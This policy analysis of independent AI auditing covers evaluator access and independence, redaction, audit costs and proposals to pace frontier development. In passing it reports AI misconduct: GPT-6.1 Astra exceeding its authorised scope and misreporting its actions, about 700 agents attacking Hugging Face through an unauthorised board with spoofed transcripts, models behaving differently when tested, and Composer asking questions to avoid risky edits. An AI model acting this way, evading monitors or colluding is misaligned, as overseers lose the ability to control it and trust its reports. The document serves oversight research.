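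The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

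A conclusion that risk is low goes out of date quickly if it rests on models' limited capabilities. At METR's rate, time horizons grow about 1.7-fold in the 97 days between the report's coverage date and the review. If the low risk had come mainly from strong safeguards, it might have lasted longer, provided they also worked on more capable models.

Two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an assessment based on much deeper access. The evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

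The private evidence also showed that one of Anthropic's public statements sounded more certain than it should have. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In public, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In private, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. No estimate of this kind is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more.

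Evaluators on site have also found problems that documents might not reveal. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic in March and one at OpenAI in October, that each uncovered new vulnerabilities in the software that monitors AI agents.

Deeper access left some questions unresolved. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to make of it. Even with complete access, an outside evaluator would still share the developers' uncertainty.

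### Whether evaluators can stay independent

Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company may be captured, meaning they come to serve the company they are supposed to examine. This can happen even if the company doesn't pay them, because they depend on it for access, work beside its staff and may hope to be invited back.

METR's terms have improved since its first work with these companies. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit. METR did that work under a nondisclosure agreement and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. By the time of the Frontier Risk Report, the four companies could no longer block publication, though they could still redact private information.

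But METR also describes how its need for good relations influenced that report. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could have withdrawn without the public knowing, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR challenged redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions.

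A rough calculation shows how much an evaluator's independence matters. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a company's models pose a high risk. Let c be the chance that an evaluator reports a low risk when the risk really is low, and m the chance of the same verdict when the risk is high. After a verdict of "low risk", the remaining chance of a high risk is

0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8c).

With a strict evaluator (c = 90%, m = 20%), it falls from 20% to about 5%. With a friendly one (c = 95%, m = 80%), it falls only to 17%. Both evaluators would publish the same conclusion, so the public needs some other way to tell them apart.

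In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) proposes judging evaluators by the evidence they publish. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, thinks it is too early to talk mainly of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to confirm or disprove. Cotra argues that evaluators should instead investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Outside scientists could then check the reasoning, and a company would find it harder to avoid scrutiny by using a friendly evaluator.

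Financial rules also help protect evaluators' independence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies supply free access and computing credits. METR relies on donations and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either. OpenAI's protocols for all four assessors include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

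Goodfire's independence is harder to assess. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to internal testing than to an audit for the public.

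Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to speak to them. OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff in autumn 2026, one of whom had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they knowingly broke the company's rules on outside contacts and warn that the dismissals have left colleagues afraid to work openly with independent safety groups. This is their own account of a disputed event, but if employees believe that speaking frankly could get them fired, permission to interview them is much less useful to evaluators.

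### Conclusions without the evidence

Redaction limits Cotra's remedy. In METR's assessment of faster progress at Anthropic, redactions hid most of the key evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This concern is reasonable, because a detailed explanation of why research is going faster could help a competitor do the same. But it also means the heaviest redactions will probably fall on the evidence about how fast AI is improving, which the public most wants to see.

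The October and November reviews show that greater access can come with tighter limits on publication. Jurkovic and colleagues published without redactions, but they had seen only one document. The November team saw far more but could publish much less of the evidence that had persuaded it.

Evaluators have therefore asked for the right to describe what they can't publish. METR provides a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Apollo calls the same idea "meta-transparency", and OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may explain the limits of its work. Apollo also says that OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. These rights let people see how much they are taking on trust, but don't let them check whether that trust is justified.

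A second group of outsiders with access to the same evidence could check the first group's judgment. Transluce's full report to the Safety and Security Committee partly allows this, but the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation and may lack the technical staff to repeat the analysis.

Companies can also ask for time to fix a problem before evaluators publish it. OpenAI's principles for assessors include such a delay, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit. But if an evaluator finds that the company's risk estimates are too low, there may be nothing to fix, and a delay mostly leaves people relying on the old estimate.

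### Too few evaluators

Good evaluators are scarce. If each of the six companies in the White House accord hosted a six-person team, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, for each of GovAI's three subjects, they would need 108 evaluators. Each evaluator would have to be skilled enough to find problems that the company's own specialists had missed, and could not own shares in that company.

METR is already busy. Its list of updates includes eight reviews, evaluations and monitoring tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems between March and early November 2026. It now has a team at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. Money doesn't seem to be the immediate limit on its work, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but training experienced evaluators takes time.

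If every company relied on METR, they would share its blind spots. OpenAI has an advantage here because it chose four groups with different methods, though each sees less than METR does at Anthropic.

Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Repeatable tests would let less experienced staff take over routine work, leaving the few experts free for open-ended investigation.

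Adding evaluators also increases the number of people who hold secrets. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and, in a later incident, had probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Secure workspaces inside the companies reduce this risk but make evaluators more dependent on the companies for equipment and permission.

### OpenAI and Altman's pledge

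On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements and calls all four evaluators good choices, but he says the terms don't meet that promise. He finds it plausible that the agreements fulfill the White House accord, as OpenAI says they do, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge when presenting them.

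Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed.

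Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside evaluators, says the company is giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and have a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally.

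Both sides can be right about the access, because evaluators may see very sensitive material within a narrow area. But the critics have the better case on the pledge. Transluce, which accepted OpenAI's terms, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. An employee who suspects a problem can usually ask a colleague or look through old messages, while Transluce's staff have to request any access beyond the agreed list.

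A narrow start may still be sensible for a company that has never hosted such evaluators at this scale. Korbak and colleagues had feared that OpenAI might end its work with METR, but the company has instead agreed to let METR examine its largest reinforcement learning run. Outsiders will have firmer evidence to judge by once they can see the requests for further access that Transluce plans to publish and the terms of its second assessment in early 2027.

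## What periodic and continuous auditing cost

A team that works inside a company for months costs more than one that tests a finished model for a few weeks. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated what an audit would cost at each of their four assurance levels.

| Level | Estimated price |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit of a few weeks to a few months |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more for an audit of several months |
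| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year |

They describe these as estimates "with very high uncertainty". The last row is the least certain, because at the time they thought AAL-3 was at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

### What the money pays for

An audit has five main costs. Some of the spending lasts for several audits, and the rest recurs each time.

| Cost | Paid once, or rarely | Paid again with every audit |
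|---|---|---|
| Computing | Developing and trying out the tests | Running the model through the tests, searching its records |
| Expert staff | Training auditors, designing tests | Probing the model, interviewing employees, writing the report |
| Secure access | Workspaces, locked-down computers, standard contracts | Vetting new people, agreeing on redactions |
| The developer's own time | Building logs and tools that outsiders can use | Answering questions, checking drafts |
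| Delayed release | Nothing | Sales lost while a finished model waits |

Staff probably account for most of the cost of a small audit. METR assumed that an expert's time costs $150 an hour in a study of how much it costs people to speed up the training of a small language model, according to The Decoder. At that rate, $300,000 buys 2,000 hours, or four people for about three months, with nothing left for computing.

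Giving auditors secure access may become more expensive. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* warns that stricter security will make it harder for outsiders to examine models, and that meaningful outside scrutiny will require new technical infrastructure. One option is a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip where auditors can test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

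An auditor's price rarely includes the developer's own time. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, says METR's Frontier Risk Report took months and involved many parties, so staff at the four companies had to spend time on it too.

Delay could cost more than everything else combined. If a new model would bring in an extra $2 billion a year, waiting three weeks for an audit would delay or lose about $115 million in sales, almost 400 times the lowest price of the audit itself. The developer's actual loss would be smaller, since revenue isn't profit and some customers will buy later. The developer can avoid the wait by letting auditors start while it is still training the model.

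### When a one-time cost comes back

The cost of developing a test set can be spread over many audits, but only until models can solve nearly all of its tasks. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, for example, once offered $0.3 million to $3 million over six months to two years for building a benchmark of realistic tasks for AI agents. METR called its enlarged set of software tasks nearly saturated a month after introducing it.

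Let F be the cost of developing the tests, L the number of years they remain useful, N the number of audits a year that use them, and V the other costs of each audit. The full cost per audit is

V + F/(NL).

If the tests cost $1.5 million to develop, each audit has $300,000 in other costs, and there are four audits a year, each audit costs about $490,000 when the tests last two years. When the tests last only six months, each audit costs $1.05 million. Faster progress can therefore double the cost of an audit even if auditors do the same work.

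If the tests last six months, using them for six companies instead of one would cut the cost per company from $1.05 million to $425,000. But any blind spots in the tests would then affect all six companies' audits.

### The price of investigating one incident

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face gives an idea of how much time and staff deeper work takes. Two METR researchers and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days on it and published a 91-page report, according to Platformer. They covered one week of the agents' activity and answered a fixed list of seven questions.

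Even this narrow task involved a lot of material. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they weren't supposed to have, and that 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The investigators also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so they couldn't assume the records were authentic.

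METR reportedly used about $400,000 worth of AI models in the six days. The three people on site would have cost about $32,000 if they worked 12 hours a day at $150 an hour each, roughly a twelfth as much. When an investigation relies on AI to read huge numbers of records, the models can therefore cost far more than the staff, who are probably the main expense in an AAL-1 audit.

METR reportedly estimated that a two-month investigation would cost $10 million or more. Sixty days of model use at the same daily rate would come to only $4 million, so the higher figure presumably covers a bigger team or a wider search.

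OpenAI's own investigation suggests that a figure in the millions is realistic. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing was worth between $4 million and $15 million, depending on which chips the company used. By early August, OpenAI had used AI agents to search more than 7 billion logs. Fortune's best guess of $7 million works out to about a tenth of a cent per log, so the total was high because there were so many logs.

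METR raised roughly $71 million in commitments in six months, which would pay for seven investigations at $10 million each if it did nothing else. It plans to spend the money on several kinds of work, including measuring what AI agents can do, testing companies' monitoring systems and assessing risks.

According to a statement quoted in *The situation we are in*, METR and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced" and are struggling to build benchmarks fast enough, keep up with developers' safety claims and do all the assessments that companies and governments request.

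### Auditing a model that changes every day

Suppose a developer updates a model every night and wants a full AAL-1 audit of each version. Even at the lowest estimated price, this would cost

365 × $300,000 = $109.5 million a year.

Auditing one model daily for a year would cost $219 million at the upper estimate of $600,000 per audit. At the lower estimate, METR's $71 million would pay for less than eight months of daily audits.

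A large AI company might be able to afford this, but it couldn't find enough auditors. If the whole price went on staff at $150 an hour, the audits would take 730,000 hours a year, which is full-time work for about 400 people. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that the organisations specialising in frontier AI safety tests probably had only a few hundred full-time employees between them, so auditing one model could occupy them all.

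The reports would also arrive late. If each audit took three weeks, 21 would be in progress at any time, and each report would describe a model 21 versions behind the current one.

### One deep audit and a nightly check

A cheaper scheme combines a yearly AAL-2 audit with automated checks of each new version. The first line of this budget is Brundage and colleagues' minimum, and the other amounts are illustrative:

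- $1 million for the deep audit
- $383,000 for nightly tests, made up of 200 agent tasks at $5 each and 5,000 short questions at one cent each
- $540,000 for two full-time people who maintain the tests and look into alerts
- $400,000 for four short investigations of the most worrying alerts

The total is about $2.3 million a year, roughly a fiftieth of the cost of daily AAL-1 audits. Only the cost of the nightly tests depends on how often the model changes. If the developer updated the model every hour and tested every version, those tests would cost about $9.2 million a year, and a smaller test set would make sense.

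Under the cheaper scheme, experts don't regularly examine new versions. Software can repeat existing tests, but it won't question an employee about a missing log or detect a kind of harm the tests don't cover. A model may also detect the nightly tests and behave differently during them.

The size of this loss depends on how often updates cause problems that the automated checks can't detect. The table uses the earlier example, in which each nightly update has a one in 1,000 chance of causing such a problem. It assumes that a deep audit takes three months and an AAL-1 audit three weeks, and that every audit finds any such problem. The last column gives the chance, just before the next report comes out, that a problem has appeared since the version described in the latest report.

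| Scheme | Cost per year | Chance of an unreported problem |
|---|---|---|
| One deep audit and nightly checks | $2.3 million | 37% |
| Two deep audits and nightly checks | $3.3 million | 24% |
| Four deep audits and nightly checks | $5.3 million | 17% |
| Daily AAL-1 audits | $110 million | 2% |

Going from one deep audit a year to four costs an extra $3 million and lowers the chance of an undetected problem by 20 percentage points. Switching to daily audits costs another $104 million and lowers it by at most 15 more. The 2% figure is also too favorable, because an AAL-1 audit can easily miss abilities that take skill to bring out. Several deep audits a year look like much better value, unless an undetected problem could do enormous harm.

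Four three-month audits a year would keep auditors working year-round. This would be close to the continuous engagement that Brundage and colleagues describe at AAL-3, and the price of $5.3 million is consistent with their figure of "several million dollars".

### Whether audits will get cheaper

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to about 0.04 cents.

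In that example the price fell 750-fold, much faster than 13-fold a year, so the rate depends on the task. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. It noted that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

Auditors benefit most from falling model prices when the difficulty of a job stays the same. If last year's best model could sort customer conversations into suspicious and harmless ones, a much cheaper model will soon be able to do it. If prices fall 13-fold in a year, a monitoring job that costs $400,000 this year would cost about $31,000 next year.

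An auditor testing the newest model has to run that model and can't substitute a cheaper one with last year's abilities. The developer may charge as much for the new model as for its predecessor, or more. Stronger models also need longer tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set.

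Suppose tests have to lengthen as fast as models' time horizons, which have grown about 6.9-fold a year since 2023, and computing use rises in proportion. If the price of running the newest model stays the same, the cost of testing it also rises about 6.9-fold a year. If that price instead falls 13-fold a year, the cost of testing roughly halves each year, since 6.9/13 is about 0.53. The true change could fall outside this range.

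Long tests can already be expensive. In the study of training speed, METR let AI models spend up to $10,000 on a single task. At that price, running 30 tasks six times each would cost $1.8 million, more than the minimum price of an AAL-2 audit.

Brundage and colleagues think that automation could make audits cheaper, and that auditors could spread the initial cost of infrastructure over time. But as missing a problem becomes more serious, it may be worth using more computing power on each audit, which could cancel out the savings. Even so, an auditor who searches 13 times as many records for the same money has a better chance of finding something.

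### Can models replace the experts?

If staff are the main expense, cheaper computing helps only if models can do the staff's work, and they are much better at some parts of it than others. A model can search a million records for a forbidden command, and a person can check any matches. Deciding whether a safety argument is convincing, or which danger to investigate next, is harder to hand to a model because there are no known correct answers to check its judgments against.

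Baig, Joren and Benton tested a similar kind of judgement in *TASTE* (2026). They gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human judges. The standard error for 92 pairs is about 5 percentage points, so the best model scored about two standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing.

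Newer models did no better when Wang repeated the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it. Models can therefore improve in general without getting better at this kind of judgement.

An auditor might try to compensate by taking a majority vote of many models. If 13 judges were each right 60% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 77% of the time, as often as the human judges. But models trained on similar data are likely to make similar mistakes, and 13 copies of one model might be little better than a single copy.

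TASTE is about research proposals, so its percentages can't be applied directly to audits. METR tested a task closer to an auditor's work when it asked models to design new evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

For now, people would have to check much of what an automated auditor concludes. Suppose models did 70% of the work in a $300,000 audit at no cost, but people had to redo half of that work to check it. The audit would cost $195,000, or 35% less, and daily audits would still cost about $71 million a year. Checking only a small sample would save much more, but people would first need evidence that the models' mistakes were rare.

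### Who pays the auditors

Donors and AI companies currently fund most independent assessments, and governments pay for their own. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR takes no fee for its risk assessments and also did the Hugging Face investigation without payment. But AI companies give it free use of their models, which can be worth $400,000 for six days of work.

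In most industries, companies pay their own auditors. This is simple and makes each company bear the cost of checking its own products. But an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become rubber stamps, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

One safeguard from other industries is to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from any one client, typically to 10% or 15%. Frontier AI has too few companies for this to work easily. An auditor that earned equal fees from all six companies in the White House accord, and had no other clients, would get 16.7% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors may need a higher limit, or clients outside frontier AI.

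Another approach is for someone other than the audited company to pay. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulator-run funds, business customers in high-stakes industries and a levy on AI companies as possible sources. They don't recommend any one of these, because there is little evidence about how well they work, but they would require outside funding at AAL-3.

Insurers have reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the ordinary risks of using AI, such as a faulty product, better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. An insurer might therefore pay for a thorough audit of a customer-service agent but take little interest in whether an internal model could escape its developer's control.

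Removing the fee doesn't make an auditor fully independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. These are good reasons to want a funder who can also guarantee access, such as a regulator. They matter less when METR publishes the evidence for its findings.

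The choice of funder matters most for smaller developers. A $300,000 AAL-1 audit would take 1.5% of annual revenue at a company making $20 million, but only 0.003% at one making $10 billion. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some small startups might decide not to launch a product if they had to undergo even the lightest audit. That could leave the market to the largest companies, which can also best afford to choose a friendly auditor.

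A levy based on revenue would spread the cost more evenly. At a rate of 0.05%, the larger company would pay $5 million a year, about the price of four deep audits with nightly checks, and the smaller one would pay $10,000. The fund could choose the auditors and decide how deeply to examine each company based on its risks, so a small company with a dangerous model could get a thorough audit that it couldn't afford on its own.

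## Slowing model changes to match the auditors

A developer can change its systems less often instead of paying for more audits. It can freeze a model between audits, release it in stages, or hold it back until it passes an audit. Companies or governments can also limit how fast capabilities grow across the industry.

### Freezing a model between audits

Under a freeze, customers use only the version that auditors have examined. The developer can keep training a private copy, which goes to the auditors at the next audit and to customers once it passes.

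With quarterly audits that take six weeks, the average detection delay is 88 days, during which customers use a changed model that auditors haven't yet reported on. A freeze prevents this but makes customers wait as long for each improvement.

A workable freeze needs an exception for emergencies, such as permission to go back to an earlier audited version or to tighten a filter. Cursor changed Composer's reward after noticing that the model was asking questions to avoid risky edits. Users could have put up with that habit for another three months, but not with a serious security flaw.

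Freezing the weights alone isn't enough. The coding agent that stopped refusing almost half of harmful requests had fixed weights but a growing store of notes. A full freeze would also cover the system prompt, the tools and the memory, but customers would lose an assistant that remembers them.

A freeze lets auditors examine a whole batch of updates before customers use it, but it doesn't make the updates themselves any safer. If each nightly update has a one in 1,000 chance of introducing a problem that the routine tests can't detect, 90 updates have an 8.6% chance of introducing at least one, whether customers get them nightly or all together.

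### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the size of the first group limits how quickly the developer can find rare problems. Fifty trusted researchers who each have 20 conversations a day would take 300 days to produce the 300,000 conversations needed to reliably reveal a problem that occurs in one of every 100,000. At the same rate per person, 5,000 customers would take three days, and about three of their conversations would go wrong.

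Trusted users are also unlikely to try to build a weapon or break into a bank, so a first stage without incidents gives little evidence about misuse, though it gives better evidence about faults that appear in ordinary work. Auditors can partly make up for the missing evidence on misuse by attacking the model themselves during the first stage, before the developer widens access.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

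OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

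Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, describes them as tests of whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its actions. The two faults are worse together, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is hard to catch.

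There seems to be no public figure for what the decision cost OpenAI. The company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 22 November, so customers waited at most 52 days beyond the planned launch. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have brought in an extra $2 billion a year, OpenAI delayed or lost up to $285 million in sales. The real loss may have been much smaller because OpenAI still had new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the decision.

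The case shows that a company will sometimes cancel a release because of alignment tests. But OpenAI ran the tests, set the passing standard and made the decision. Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for its choice but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. An outside auditor with the power to block a release would address this objection.

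A developer that holds a model back also has to decide what to do next. If it keeps retraining the model and repeating the same tests, a bad version may eventually pass by luck. Suppose an unsafe version has a 10% chance of passing. If the developer tries five unsafe versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Auditors can reduce this risk by keeping some tests in reserve for the version that finally passes.

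### Amodei's proposal

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

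The plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

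Amodei calls the first step the key to verifying any promise to slow down. The evaluators would check that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. He defines pacing as companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, without having to stop training, while outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

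He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Amodei still rejects a full pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

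### How much slower would be enough

The earlier precursor example gives a rough estimate of how much slower progress would lengthen the warning time. In that example, an invented gap of 8 index points separates the warning sign from the dangerous ability, and auditors and developers need 86 days to test and respond. The table shows the warning time at Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 points a year, at half that pace, and at about a third of it.

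| | 29 points a year | 14.5 points a year | 9.3 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 101 days | 201 days | 314 days |
| Jump of 5.8 points | 28 days | 55 days | 86 days |

Halving the pace of capability growth would be more than enough if growth were steady, but a jump the size of Mythos Preview's would require cutting it by about two thirds. Smaller jumps would also help, since at half the present pace, 86 days is enough if no jump exceeds 4.6 points. A good pacing rule would therefore limit both the average rate of growth and how much stronger each model is than the last one auditors examined.

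A badly designed limit could produce the jumps that auditors find hardest to handle. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn of an "overhang", meaning progress that companies have made but not yet used. If a cap lasted six months while research kept adding 29 points a year, lifting it could release up to 14.5 points at once, two and a half times the jump at Mythos Preview. Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap, because the benefit of the extra time may outweigh the harm from the later acceleration. Governments could lift the cap gradually or limit the research itself.

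### What a limit would measure

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed basing limits partly on how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th token of a test text with N tokens, its log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ.

A lower L means better predictions. At L = 0.69, the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 50%. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to emerge between about L = 0.70 and L = 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specified milestone.

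Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Crossing this range would have taken about 11 months at the old rate but would take 47 days at the new one, five days longer than a six-week audit.

Companies can't simply compare their log-perplexity figures. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, so that −ln p adds up to 900 for each. A model that splits the text into 1,000 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.90, while one that splits it into 1,300 has 0.69. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, and Larsen and colleagues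 think a third party could easily create a shared test text.

Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, so it would appear far from the limit while remaining extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but detecting subtler ones would require access to the training data and methods.

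Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered Pachocki on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be. As oaoage summarises, a limit based on it would miss the gains from reinforcement learning and have two other drawbacks. Developers can change the figure by altering the training mix or the format of the test. A cap could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the kind of training through which Composer learned its tricks, and that might be more dangerous.

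Kaplan therefore wants to combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A capability index can measure general capability. To measure evasion, an evaluator could give an agent a forbidden side task and count how often the company's monitor misses it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to monitor such figures.

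### Why a compute limit could miss strong models

Kaplan also reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that many took considerably fewer. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to that post notes that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

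California's SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would miss any strong model below that level. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that relying on this threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

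Lowering the threshold once would help only for a while. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, after about 2.1 years developers can use 10²⁵ operations to match a model that originally took 10²⁶. Regulators would have to either keep lowering the threshold, which would cover more and more ordinary models, or add a test of what models can do.

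Efficient training also makes an international agreement harder to enforce. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training, performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. Completing a run of 10²⁶ operations in that time would take about 32,000 such chips. A run of 10²⁵ would take about 3,200, and a cluster of that size would be much easier to hide.

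In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that a company spends on making its models more capable. The company would log each job's chip-hours, purpose, user, model and data, sort the jobs into categories, and publish the totals. In their example, the limit cuts the share for capabilities research from 66% to 20% and leaves 51% for serving customers.

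Dean and Larsen say that a company determined to cheat could defeat simple logging, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure. If this means 6 percentage points, a company that reported 20% might really be using 26%, still far below 66%. Evaluators would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, could make it both safer and more useful.

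### Whether there are safety claims to verify

Cotra's doubts about verifying safety claims also apply to promises to slow down. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it. No company's public safety claims cover all the important questions about loss of control.

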